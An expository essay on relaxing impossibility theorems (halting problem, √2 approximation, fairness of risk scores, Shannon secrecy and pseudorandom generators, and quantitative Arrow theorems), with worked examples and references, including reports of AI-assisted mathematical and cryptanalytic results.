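# Approximate and quantitative versions of impossibility theorems

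## What it means to relax an impossibility theorem

An impossibility theorem, or no-go theorem, is a proof that no object satisfies every requirement on a stated list. One of the oldest is that no fraction multiplied by itself gives exactly 2. In computer science, no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it eventually stops. In economics, Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions. The requirements in these theorems are exact, so the square must equal 2 with no error, and the algorithm must be right about every program. To relax such a theorem is to replace an exact requirement with a weaker one, measured by a number or by a limit on resources or precision, and then ask whether anything meets the new list.

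Relaxing a requirement means weakening it without dropping it entirely. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023), a philosophical essay on no-go theorems, compares the assumptions behind such a theorem to dials, and cites Arrow's theorem as an impossibility that opened up many lines of research. The comparison suits relaxation because one can weaken an assumption slightly and see what changes.

### Every object fails somewhere

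MacIver (2018), in *Self-defeating objects and diagonal arguments*, summarises a point from the mathematician Terence Tao that one can almost always recast "no such object exists" as "every object is defeated by some other object". There is no largest number, because every number n is smaller than n + 1. There is no perfect halting algorithm, because every algorithm gives a wrong answer, or no answer, on some program. In this form the theorem guarantees at least one failure per object, but it doesn't establish how many others there are or how bad they are.

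In at least one model of computation, an algorithm can decide the halting problem for almost all programs. *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, by Hamkins and Miasnikov, studies Turing machines, which are simplified models of computers. A head moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing 0s and 1s, and a table of n "states" determines its next move. In their version the tape has a left end, and if the head moves past it, the computation ends without counting as a halt. Suppose one of the (4(n+1))²ⁿ possible programs is chosen at random, with n large. Early in the run, the machine keeps entering states it has not visited before. Each new state is equally likely to send the head left or right, so the head moves as if a fair coin were tossed at each step. A head that starts at the left end and keeps moving this way eventually falls off with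 probability 1. An algorithm can therefore run each program for just n steps, and the share of n-state programs it decides tends to 100% as n grows.

That result depends on how one writes programs. Hamkins and Miasnikov concede that their argument does not work for a tape that is infinite in both directions. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015), in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, considered programming languages in which the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than in any other language. They showed that each such language has a fixed positive fraction such that every algorithm fails on at least that fraction of the programs of length up to n, for infinitely many n. An algorithm with fewer errors would make it possible to describe the number of halting programs in fewer bits than that number requires. So the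 exact theorem does not determine whether an algorithm's failures can be made rare.

Confusing the two leads to disputes. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, used results from learning theory to prove that every computable language model must sometimes produce false output, whatever its design or training data. Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, replied that even if the errors fall on infinitely many inputs, good enough data and algorithms can make their total probability as small as one likes. The two results are compatible. For example, there are infinitely many texts longer than a million pages, but hardly anyone will ever enter one. It is also an open question how severe the failures are. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) points out that "I don't know"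 differs from the true answer but is not a wrong answer in the ordinary sense.

### The square root of 2, worked through

If a fraction p/q squared to exactly 2, then p² would equal 2q². Squaring a number doubles the count of 2s in its prime factorization, so p² has an even number of 2s and 2q² has an odd number. The difference p² − 2q² is therefore never zero for positive whole numbers p and q.

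Now ask only that p/q come close to √2. Start with 3/2 and keep replacing p/q by (p + 2q)/(p + q), which gives 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70 and so on. Multiplying out shows that

(p + 2q)² − 2(p + q)² = −(p² − 2q²).

For 3/2 the difference p² − 2q² is 9 − 8 = 1, so along the sequence it alternates between 1 and −1 while q keeps growing. Dividing by q² shows that (p/q)² differs from 2 by exactly 1/q², so the fractions get arbitrarily close to √2.

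The impossibility returns as a price. Since (√2 − p/q)(√2 + p/q) = 2 − p²/q², the error is

|√2 − p/q| = |2q² − p²| / (q²(√2 + p/q)).

The numerator of this expression is a nonzero whole number, so it is at least 1. For any fraction between 1 and 3/2, the bracket in the denominator is less than 3, so the error exceeds 1/(3q²).

| Fraction | p² − 2q² | Error | 1/(3q²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 1 | 0.0858 | 0.0833 |
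| 7/5 | −1 | 0.0142 | 0.0133 |
| 17/12 | 1 | 0.00245 | 0.00231 |
| 41/29 | −1 | 0.000420 | 0.000396 |
| 99/70 | 1 | 0.0000722 | 0.0000680 |

For 99/70, the two quantities that would have to be equal are 99² = 9801 and 2 × 70² = 9800. They differ by 1, the smallest difference possible, yet the error in approximating √2 is still above 1/14,700. An error of at most one millionth requires a denominator of at least 578, and the fraction 1393/985, three steps further along the sequence, achieves it. The fact that 2q² − p² is a nonzero whole number proves both the exact theorem and the lower bound on the denominator needed for a given accuracy.

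### What one can relax

Mathematicians usually write a tolerance as ε (epsilon), a positive number that can be chosen as small as one likes, as in "p/q is within ε of √2". They usually call a second small quantity δ (delta). A typical statement with both is that anything that violates the requirement by at most ε is within δ of something that satisfies it. In other settings δ is a probability of failure, as in "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most ε".

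The relaxation of the halting problem concerned how often a method fails, which is defined only once each input has a probability. The relaxation for √2 concerned the size of the failure, since no fraction equals √2 but some are closer than others. *Approximate Morphisms* (Myers, 2023) also measures the size of failure, for functions that must never increase the distance between two points. Its measure is the largest amount by which the function increases any such distance, and a value of zero means that the function meets the requirement exactly.

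One can also ask how far an object is from one that satisfies the requirements. The distance between two rules that turn inputs into outputs is the fraction of inputs, under a stated probability distribution, on which their outputs differ. For example, suppose three voters each say yes or no by tossing a fair coin. Majority rule and the rule that voter 1 decides alone differ only when voters 2 and 3 both oppose voter 1, so the distance between them is 1/4. If voters 2 and 3 instead each agree with voter 1 nine times in ten, independently, the distance falls to 1/100, though neither rule has changed. The rule that voter 1 decides alone is a typical degenerate solution, an object that satisfies a list of exact requirements but nobody wants.

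Some requirements have to hold against an opponent, and there one can limit his resources. Somebody guessing a secret string of n bits will succeed if he has time to try all 2ⁿ possibilities. Suppose he may make only a polynomial number of guesses, such as n² or n³. His chance is then at most n³/2ⁿ or thereabouts, and this is negligible in the technical sense: smaller than one over every polynomial in n, once n is large enough. The quantity 1/2ⁿ drops below 1/n¹⁰ for good at n = 59, and below any other such power at some later point. By contrast 1/n¹⁰ is not negligible, however tiny it looks, because n¹⁰ attempts, still a polynomial number, would make success likely. (Suzuki and colleagues use "negligible" more loosely, for a probability that one can make as small as one likes.)

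Another relaxation is to allow measurements of limited precision, though physicists dispute what this achieves. The Kochen–Specker theorem in quantum mechanics rules out the idea that measurements reveal pre-existing values that do not depend on what else is measured alongside. Meyer (1999), in *Finite precision measurement nullifies the Kochen-Specker theorem*, objected that real instruments cannot distinguish the full set of measurements from a subset that comes arbitrarily close to each of them, just as no ruler can distinguish √2 from a nearby fraction. *A Kochen-Specker Theorem for Imprecisely Specified Measurements* argues in reply that a slight change in the apparatus changes the outcome probabilities only slightly, so the conflict with experiment remains. *The Kochen-Specker Theorem for Finite Precision Spin 1-Measurements* recovers a version of the theorem when the uncertainty is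 below a certain level and the pattern of errors rotates with the apparatus. The effect of finite precision therefore depends largely on how the errors behave.

Finally, one can allow more, or even unlimited, time. A procedure that answers "never stops" for every program, and changes its answer if the program stops, is eventually right about each program. But no general method can tell its user whether the current answer is final. Bienvenu and colleagues examined how long one must wait until all but a given fraction of the halting programs up to a given length have halted. Their answer involves the busy beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

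### Four possible outcomes

Sometimes the limit still holds when the requirements are relaxed, because anything that nearly satisfies them is close to a degenerate solution or a special case. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved such a theorem about scores that estimate, for example, a defendant's probability of being arrested again. They set three requirements for scores given to two groups. In each group, a fraction v of the people with score v should turn out positive (calibration). The people who turn out positive should have the same average score in both groups, and so should the people who turn out negative (balance).

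Let r be a group's base rate, the fraction of its members who turn out positive. Calibration makes the scores in the group add up to the number of positives. If the positives have average score γ, they account for a share γ of that total and the negatives account for the rest, so the negatives' average score is (1 − γ) × r/(1 − r). Exact balance requires both γ and the negatives' average to be the same in both groups, so either the base rates are equal, or γ = 1 and the score predicts perfectly. With equal base rates, giving everybody the same score meets all three conditions. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, call constant and perfect scores degenerate for this kind of reason: a constant score carries no information, and a perfect one needs an outcome that somebody can predict without error. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can approximately meet their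 conditions only if the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect.

A limit may instead shrink as the system grows. The share of programs that Hamkins and Miasnikov's algorithm leaves undecided on a one-ended tape tends to zero as the number of states increases.

In other cases, the impossibility persists as the requirement is relaxed, until a sharp threshold is reached. The *Bibliographic guide to the foundations of quantum mechanics and quantum information* records that in 1982 Wootters and Zurek derived from the linearity of quantum mechanics that no machine can make two perfect copies of an arbitrary quantum state. *Optimal universal and state-dependent quantum cloning*, by Bruß, DiVincenzo and colleagues, established how good approximate copies can be. Fidelity measures the agreement between copy and original, with 1 for a perfect copy. The best machine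 that works equally well on every state reaches exactly 5/6, so a fidelity of 0.83 is achievable but 0.84 is not.

Relaxing an impossibility theorem may remove the impossibility entirely. No fraction equals √2, but for any fixed positive tolerance, some fraction is within that tolerance of √2. An impossibility returns only if one also limits the size of the denominator.

### Why the rate matters

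Anderson (1986), in *“Almost” implies “near”*, proved for a wide class of properties that an object which almost satisfies the property is near one that satisfies it exactly. Such a theorem can be true but useless in practice if the object must be extremely close to satisfying the property before the theorem places it usefully near an exact solution. Let ε be the amount by which the object violates the property and δ its distance to an exact solution, and suppose we want δ to be at most 0.01. If the theorem guarantees δ ≤ 10ε, the dependence is linear and an ε of 0.001 is enough. If it guarantees only δ ≤ √ε, the dependence is polynomial, because ε must shrink like the square of δ, and ε must be 0.0001. If it guarantees only δ ≤ 1/log₂(1/ε), the dependence is exponential and ε must be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is too small for anyone to verify by experiment.

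Matsui Smola and Smola obtained a linear bound for a different pair of fairness requirements, equal selection rates and equal error rates. For a yes-or-no decision, the signal is the gap between the rate at which it selects people who turn out positive and the rate at which it selects the others. The signal can be at most the sum of the two tolerances divided by the difference in base rates. With base rates 20 points apart and tolerances of one point each, the signal is at most 0.1, and halving the tolerances halves this limit. Kleinberg and colleagues obtained a square-root bound for their three conditions. The deviation from one of the special cases is at most √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4), which is about 0.105 when ε is 0.01.

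The rate also explains how Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, could report, from analysis and from experiments on five datasets, that small tolerances leave a large set of acceptable models. They work with yes-or-no predictions and an exact identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Let p be the base rate, FPR the share of actual negatives who are wrongly flagged, FNR the share of actual positives who are missed, and PPV the share of flagged people who are actually positive. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 40%. In the first, a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% give an FPR of 20%. In the second, a PPV of 77% and an FNR of 22% give an FPR of about 15.5%. All three measures agree to within five points across the groups, although the base rates differ by ten points and the predictions are far from perfect.

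This does not refute Kleinberg and colleagues. At a tolerance of 10%, which Bell and colleagues consider acceptable in some settings, the square-root bound is about 0.54, so it permits base rates up to 54 percentage points apart. The comparison is rough, because Kleinberg and colleagues measure tolerance by ratios and Bell and colleagues by differences, on somewhat different quantities. But at an ε of one in ten thousand, the bound permits a gap of only one percentage point, which is nearly as strict as the exact theorem.

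## Secret messages: small leaks versus limited eavesdroppers

In the fairness theorems, a modest tolerance made a wide range of scores acceptable. In encryption, allowing a small leak or limiting the eavesdropper's resources achieves almost nothing on its own. Doing both removes the impossibility, if an unproved assumption holds.

The theorem concerns a sender and a receiver who share a secret key chosen at random beforehand. The sender combines the key with a message to produce a ciphertext, and the receiver uses the key to recover the message. An eavesdropper sees the ciphertext and knows both procedures but not the key. Claude Shannon proved in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

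### Perfect secrecy and the one-time pad

A scheme has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext never changes the probability of any message. If Eve thinks the message is 70% likely to be "attack" and 30% likely to be "retreat", those probabilities must stay the same after she sees the ciphertext. Equivalently, every message must have the same probability of producing any given ciphertext when the key is chosen at random.

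The one-time pad achieves this. The message is a string of n bits, and the key is another, chosen by n coin tosses. The sender compares them position by position, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, which is called XOR. *Lecture 4* (Moraitaki and Pulling, 2026), notes from a cryptography course at MIT, gives the example of the message 00011 and the key 10111, which produce the ciphertext 10100. XORing the ciphertext with the key again restores the message. But the message 11111 with the key 01011 also produces 10100. For any message and any ciphertext, exactly one key turns the first into the second, so every ciphertext has probability 1/2ⁿ whatever the message was.

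The sender can safely use each key only once. If two messages share a key, XORing their ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two messages, which is often enough to recover both. American codebreakers read some Soviet intelligence traffic of the 1940s because the Soviets had used some pad pages twice. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte in secret must therefore first share a gigabyte of key.

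Shannon's theorem shows that every perfectly secret scheme needs at least as many keys as messages. Let K be the number of keys and N the number of messages. Each key decrypts any ciphertext Eve might see to at most one message, so at most K messages can lie behind that ciphertext. If K is less than N, Eve can rule out at least one message that was possible before, and the scheme is not perfectly secret. If keys and messages are both strings of bits, the key must therefore be at least as long as the message.

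### Allowing a small leak

Barak (2010) observes in *Lecture 2* that a scheme with a leak of 10⁻⁶, or perhaps 10⁻¹⁰⁰, would be as good in practice as a perfect one. It would be very useful if such a leak allowed shorter keys.

We can measure the leak with a test that takes a message and a ciphertext and outputs yes or no. The ciphertext is either a genuine encryption of the message or a sample from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the message. The scheme leaks at most ε if every test's rate of yes outputs differs by at most ε between the two cases. Dodis uses this definition in *Shannon Impossibility, Revisited* (2012) to prove that K must still be at least (1 − ε)N.

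His proof gives Eve unlimited time and lets her run the following test. She decrypts the ciphertext with every possible key and answers yes if any of the results is the message. On a genuine pair she always answers yes, because one of the keys is the right one. An unrelated ciphertext decrypts to at most K different messages, one for each key, so a message drawn uniformly from all N is among them with probability at most K/N. Her rates of yes answers therefore differ by at least 1 − K/N. If the leak is at most ε, then 1 − K/N ≤ ε, which rearranges to

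K ≥ (1 − ε)N.

Dodis also covers schemes whose decryption fails with some probability γ, and there the bound becomes K ≥ (1 − ε − γ)N.

Taking logarithms gives the number of bits by which the key can be shorter than the message, which is at most log₂(1/(1 − ε)).

| Leak ε | Most bits of key saved |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0145 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.999 | 10.0 |
| 0.999999 | 19.9 |

A leak of 1/2 saves one bit of key. For example, a one-time pad whose first key bit is always 0 has half as many possible keys, but it sends the first bit of the message unencrypted. A test that checks whether the first bits of the message and ciphertext match accepts every genuine pair and half of the unrelated pairs, so the leak is 1/2. Dodis proves that in general the saving in key can never exceed the leak, if the leak is measured in bits of information about the message.

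Barak's version of the result shows how well an eavesdropper, Eve, can do when the key is one bit too short. Suppose keys have n bits and messages n + 1, and that the key and the message together determine the ciphertext. Let S be the set of ciphertexts that the all-zeros message can produce. S has at most 2ⁿ members, one per key. Under any single key, different messages have different ciphertexts, so at most half of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ messages encrypt to ciphertexts in S. Averaging over the keys, some message must encrypt to a ciphertext in S under at most half of them. Suppose Eve knows that the sender tossed a coin to choose between that message and the all-zeros one. She guesses all zeros whenever the ciphertext is in S. She is always right when the message was all zeros and right at least half the time when it was the other, so she succeeds with probability at least 3/4.

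For a 128-bit key and a million-bit message, the bound requires ε to be at least 1 − 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁸⁷², so such a scheme provides no useful secrecy against an eavesdropper with unlimited time.

### Limiting the eavesdropper

The test in Dodis's proof takes an enormous amount of computation. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. It seems reasonable to require secrecy only against attacks that somebody could carry out.

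But if Eve's time is limited and the leak must still be exactly zero, Shannon's bound applies in full. Eve can pick one key at random, decrypt the ciphertext once, and answer yes if the result is the message. If the ciphertext does encrypt that message, she has at least a 1/K chance of picking the right key. If the two are unrelated, her result matches the message with probability at most 1/N. A leak of zero means that she answers yes equally often in both cases, so 1/K is at most 1/N, and K is again at least N. Dodis shows that Eve doesn't need to decrypt, only to have time to read the message and the ciphertext and compare them with one pair fixed in advance. If no such comparison gives her an advantage, each ciphertext is equally likely whichever message was sent, which is perfect secrecy.

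Both concessions are therefore necessary. With unlimited time, Eve can break a short key by brute-force search, and however little time she has, she might guess the key, so the leak cannot be exactly zero. With a 128-bit key and a long message, guessing gives her an advantage of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, which is unavoidable but small enough to tolerate. Cryptographers had long assumed that both concessions were necessary, though Dodis reports that he could not find a clean proof in print.

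| | Eve's time unlimited | Eve's time limited |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | K ≥ N | K ≥ N |
| Leak of at most ε | K ≥ (1 − ε)N | Short keys possible, if one-way functions exist |

In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Goldwasser and Micali allowed small leaks and also limited the eavesdropper's computing power. They proved that, assuming certain computations are hard, an adversary with polynomially bounded resources would find it hard on average to extract any information about the message. Textbooks usually present the requirement as a game in which Eve names two messages, the sender encrypts one of them at random, and Eve guesses which. The scheme is computationally secure if every Eve who runs in time polynomial in the key length guesses correctly with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount.

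### Stretching a short key

The standard way to meet this definition keeps the one-time pad but replaces its long random key with a string computed from a short key. A pseudorandom generator is a fixed, efficient procedure G that turns a short random string into a longer one. No polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. To send a million-bit message with a 128-bit key k, the sender computes a million bits G(k) and XORs them with the message. The receiver computes the same G(k) and XORs it with the ciphertext to recover the message.

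G(k) can take at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values for a string of its length, so it is far from uniformly distributed. An observer with unlimited time could list these values and check whether a given string was among them. The definition requires only that no feasible test can distinguish G(k) from a random string.

Moraitaki and Pulling describe how to build a generator that adds a million bits from one that adds only one. Suppose g turns 128 random bits into 129 bits that look random. The construction applies g to the key, outputs the last bit, and feeds the other 128 bits back into g. It repeats this until it has output a million bits.

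The proof that the result is safe uses a series of strings in which coin tosses gradually replace the generator's output. In string number j, the first j bits are coin tosses, and the rest come from running the procedure on 128 fresh random bits. String 0 is the real output, and string 1,000,000 consists entirely of coin tosses. Strings j and j + 1 differ only in whether 129 particular bits came from g or from coin tosses. If a test could distinguish the two ends of the series with advantage ε, it would distinguish some neighbouring pair with advantage at least ε/1,000,000, and it would then be a test against g itself. So if no feasible test has an advantage above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ against g, none has an advantage above about 2⁻⁸⁰ against the full million bits. Losses of this kind are one reason "negligible" is defined so that a negligible quantity multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible.

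It remains to show that a good generator makes the encryption secure. Kalai (2025), in *Lecture 3*, does so with a reduction, a proof that converts any successful attack on the encryption into a successful test against the generator. Suppose Eve can tell which of two messages the sender encrypted 51% of the time. Somebody who receives a string r of a million bits, and wants to know whether it came from G or from coin tosses, can use her as follows:

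1. Toss a coin to choose one of the two messages.
2. XOR that message with r and give Eve the result.
3. Answer "generator" if she identifies the message correctly, and "coin tosses" if she does not.

If r came from G, Eve is attacking the real scheme and is right 51% of the time. If r came from coin tosses, she is attacking a one-time pad, and perfect secrecy means she is right exactly 50% of the time. The procedure therefore answers "generator" one percentage point more often when r came from G than when it came from coin tosses. It takes hardly any longer than Eve does, and one percentage point is not negligible, so G is not a pseudorandom generator.

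### The price is an unproved assumption

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A function f is hard to reverse if every polynomial-time algorithm, given f(x) for a random input x, has only a negligible chance of finding any input with that output. One candidate squares a number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a product of two large primes. Michael Rabin showed that reversing this function is as hard as finding the two primes.

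Moraitaki and Pulling cite a theorem by Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby that any one-way function is enough to build a pseudorandom generator. Dodis mentions the converse, that any scheme that beats Shannon's bound implies that one-way functions exist. Anyone who wants short keys therefore has to assume that one-way functions exist.

The assumption in turn implies that P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class of those for which an algorithm can check evidence for a yes in polynomial time. "Does some key decrypt this ciphertext to this message?" is in NP, because anyone with the key can check that it does. If P equalled NP, Eve could replace the brute-force test from Dodis's proof with one that runs in polynomial time, and the bound K ≥ (1 − ε)N would apply to limited eavesdroppers as well.

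Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it. In November 2026 a research version of Anthropic's model Claude proved VP ≠ VNP, a related statement about algebraic computations, but this leaves P versus NP open (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). Even a proof of P ≠ NP might not be enough for cryptography. It would show that every fast algorithm fails on some instances of certain problems, whereas a cipher needs randomly chosen instances to be hard. For example, subset sum, the problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total, is among the hardest problems in NP in the worst case, but that does not settle how hard it is for random lists. Russell Impagliazzo coined the name "Pessiland" for the possible world in which hard random instances are plentiful but one-way functions do not exist.

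Even if one-way functions exist, "polynomial" and "negligible" describe what happens as keys grow longer, and guarantee nothing about a key of 128 bits or any other fixed length. The security of a particular key is estimated from the best known attack, so the estimate changes as attacks improve. For example, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers set two records in 16 days for factoring the kind of number RSA encryption relies on. They set the second with Claude's help, on a number 896 bits long.

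Asymptotic and practical estimates can also differ. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems that underlie new encryption standards. Its running time grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than experts had thought possible. Yet CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concluded that at the sizes in actual use the algorithm needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far out of practical reach. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the systems affected. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there, so earlier estimates of security were too high.

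Limiting Eve's memory instead of her time avoids both the unproved assumption and the shifting estimates. Suppose a public source broadcasts more random bits than she can store. The sender and receiver use a short shared key to select positions in the broadcast, and combine the bits they find there into a one-time pad. During the broadcast, Eve does not know which positions they are using, and once it ends she cannot recover the bits she did not store. Cryptographers have proved that her chance of learning anything is tiny but not zero, even if she has unlimited computing power. The method requires an enormous supply of public randomness and a reliable upper limit on how much of it she can store.

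## Arrow's theorem when the group ranking may occasionally be cyclic

Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting still holds approximately when the group ranking may occasionally be cyclic, unlike Shannon's bound on key length, which fails once one allows a small leak and also limits the eavesdropper. Suppose voters' rankings are random and independent, and a rule settles each pair of alternatives separately. If the rule produces cyclic group rankings only very rarely, it must be close to a rule that nobody wants, such as a dictatorship.

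### Condorcet's cycle

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proposed choosing among three alternatives by holding a majority vote on each pair. He noticed that the results may not fit together:

| Voter | Ranking | a over b? | b over c? | c over a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | c, a, b | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | b, c, a | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | | yes | yes | yes |

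The group prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Such a cycle leaves it without a first choice. Arrow asked whether some other way of combining rankings would avoid cycles. He proved in 1950, and in a refined form in 1963, that with three or more alternatives no rule meets all of these conditions:

- Transitivity: the group's preferences never form a cycle.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's choice between a and b depends only on which voters prefer a to b, and not on where they place c.
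- Unanimity: if every voter prefers a to b, so does the group.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose ranking the group always adopts.

Under independence, the rule decides each pair of alternatives separately. A dictatorship meets the first three conditions and is the degenerate solution.

The exact theorem guarantees only that, if a rule meets the other conditions, at least one profile (a full list of the voters' rankings) leads to a cycle. With three alternatives and n voters there are 6ⁿ profiles, so for 100 voters that could be one profile in 6.5 × 10⁷⁷. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, remarks that if cycles were that rare, one could argue that Arrow's theorem does not hold in practice.

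How often cycles occur depends on the probability distribution over voters' rankings. The usual choice is impartial culture, which assumes that each voter's ranking is drawn independently and uniformly at random. O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, concedes that this may seem unrealistic but defends it as a basis for comparing rules when one knows nothing else. Under impartial culture, three voters ranking three candidates produce a majority cycle on 12 of the 216 profiles, or one in 18. Correlation between voters can change this probability. For example, voters who all agree never produce a majority cycle.

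### Kalai's argument

Gil Kalai's *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem* (2002) gave a formula for the chance of a transitive outcome with three alternatives. The argument is simplest when all three contests use the same rule f and f is odd, meaning that the result switches if every voter switches sides. An odd rule is also balanced, which means each side wins half the time.

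Let xᵢ be +1 if voter i prefers a to b and −1 if he prefers b to a. Define yᵢ the same way for b and c, and zᵢ for c and a. A voter with a proper ranking never has all three equal, because that would be a cycle. Likewise, the group's preferences are cyclic exactly when f(x), f(y) and f(z) are all equal.

Any such rule can be written as a polynomial in the votes. For example, majority rule with three voters is

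½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The squares of the coefficients, called Fourier weights, add up to 1 because f² is always 1 and the product of two different terms averages to zero over random votes. Let Wₖ be the total weight on terms that involve exactly k voters. Majority rule with three voters has W₁ = 3/4 and W₃ = 1/4, while a dictatorship, f = x₁, has W₁ = 1. In an odd rule, every term involves an odd number of voters.

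For three signs u, v and w, the expression ¾ − ¼(uv + vw + wu) equals 0 if all three are equal and 1 otherwise. Its average, with the three group results as the signs, is therefore the chance of a transitive outcome. By symmetry the three products have the same average, so this chance is

¾ − ¾ × (average of f(x)f(y)).

A voter's xᵢ and yᵢ agree in only two of the six rankings, namely a, b, c and c, b, a. The product xᵢyᵢ therefore averages 2/6 − 4/6 = −1/3. Since voters are independent, a product of k such factors averages (−1/3)ᵏ. When one multiplies out f(x)f(y), the terms that pair different sets of voters average to zero, and what remains is −W₁/3 − W₃/27 − W₅/243 and so on. Hence

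chance of transitivity = ¾ + W₁/4 + W₃/36 + W₅/324 + …

For three-voter majority this gives 3/4 + 3/16 + 1/144 = 17/18, which agrees with the count of profiles.

The weights add up to 1, and any weight that is not on single voters contributes at most 1/36 of its size. So

chance of transitivity ≤ ¾ + W₁/4 + (1 − W₁)/36 = 7/9 + (2/9)W₁.

If cycles never happen, W₁ equals 1 and f has the form c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. Switching voter i's vote changes this sum by 2|cᵢ|. Since f is always +1 or −1, the change must be 0 or 2, so each |cᵢ| is 0 or 1. The squares of the cᵢ add up to 1, so exactly one cᵢ is nonzero. The rule therefore always follows one voter or always opposes that voter, and unanimity excludes the second case. This proves Arrow's theorem for odd rules.

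The same inequality shows that if cycles occur with probability ε, then W₁ is at least 1 − 4.5ε. The last step uses a stability theorem, which is of Anderson's “almost implies near” kind. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor proved that if W₁ ≥ 1 − δ, the distance from f to a rule that follows or opposes a single voter is at most a constant times δ. O'Donnell (2021) gives the sharper bound of δ/4 plus terms that matter less as δ shrinks. With δ = 4.5ε, the distance is at most about 1.1ε. So if a rule produces a cycle in one election in 1,000, there is a single voter whom it either follows or opposes in all but at most about one contest in 900.

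*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) includes a proof of the stability theorem. Let ℓ = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ be the part of f that involves single voters. If W₁ is nearly 1, ℓ is usually close to f, so ℓ² is usually close to 1. Since ℓ² equals W₁ plus a sum of cross terms 2cᵢcⱼxᵢxⱼ, that sum is usually close to zero. A quadratic polynomial in random signs can be close to zero on almost all inputs only if its average square is small. Here the average square is the sum of 4cᵢ²cⱼ² over all pairs of voters, which is small only if one voter has nearly all the weight.

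### How majority rule compares

With many voters, the margins in the a–b and b–c contests behave like two normally distributed quantities with correlation −1/3. Their signs agree with probability 1 − arccos(−1/3)/π, about 0.392, so f(x)f(y) averages about −0.216. The formula gives a 91.2% chance of transitivity and an 8.8% chance of a cycle. Georges Guilbaud stated this result in a footnote in 1952, and O'Donnell credits the first published proof to Garman and Kamien in 1968.

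Other odd rules show how closely transitivity follows W₁:

| Rule for each contest | W₁ | Upper bound | Chance of transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter decides | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of 3 voters | 0.75 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Majority of many voters | 0.64 | 91.9% | 91.2% |
| Majority of 51 equal, populous states, each decided by majority | 0.41 | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| An alternative wins if an odd number of many voters prefer it | 0 | 77.8% | 75.0% |

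Every term in the formula is positive, so no odd rule does worse than 75%, the figure for three independent coin tosses.

A fair rule cannot do much better than majority. O'Donnell shows that if all voters have the same coefficient, W₁ is at most 2/π in the limit of many voters, which caps the probability of a transitive ranking at 91.9%. A deeper theorem by Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz lowers the cap to 91.2%, the value for majority, for any balanced rule under which each voter has only a small chance of changing a result. Mossel finds this surprising because Condorcet had used majority rule to demonstrate the problem of cyclic rankings.

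Cycles become much more common as the number of alternatives grows. With k alternatives and many voters, the chance that some alternative beats all the others by majority falls roughly like 1/k. The chance that the whole group ranking is free of cycles falls much faster, like e raised to a negative multiple of k^(5/3).

### Rules that favour one alternative

Kalai's stability result covers only balanced rules on three alternatives. As *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) observes, this left open whether unbalanced rules could avoid cycles with high probability. Some do. Suppose a beats b unless every voter prefers b, a beats c unless every voter prefers c, and majority vote decides between b and c. This rule meets independence and unanimity and has no dictator, so by Arrow's theorem it must sometimes produce a cycle, but it does so only when every voter ranks the same alternative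 above a. *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Keller, 2010) reports that the probability of a cycle with n voters is at most 0.471ⁿ, which for 100 voters is about 2 × 10⁻³³.

The rule is far from any dictatorship. It almost always ranks a first, while any given voter does so a third of the time, so its ranking differs from each voter's on at least about two thirds of profiles. The right measure is therefore the distance to the nearest rule that satisfies independence and never produces a cycle, rather than the distance to the nearest dictatorship.

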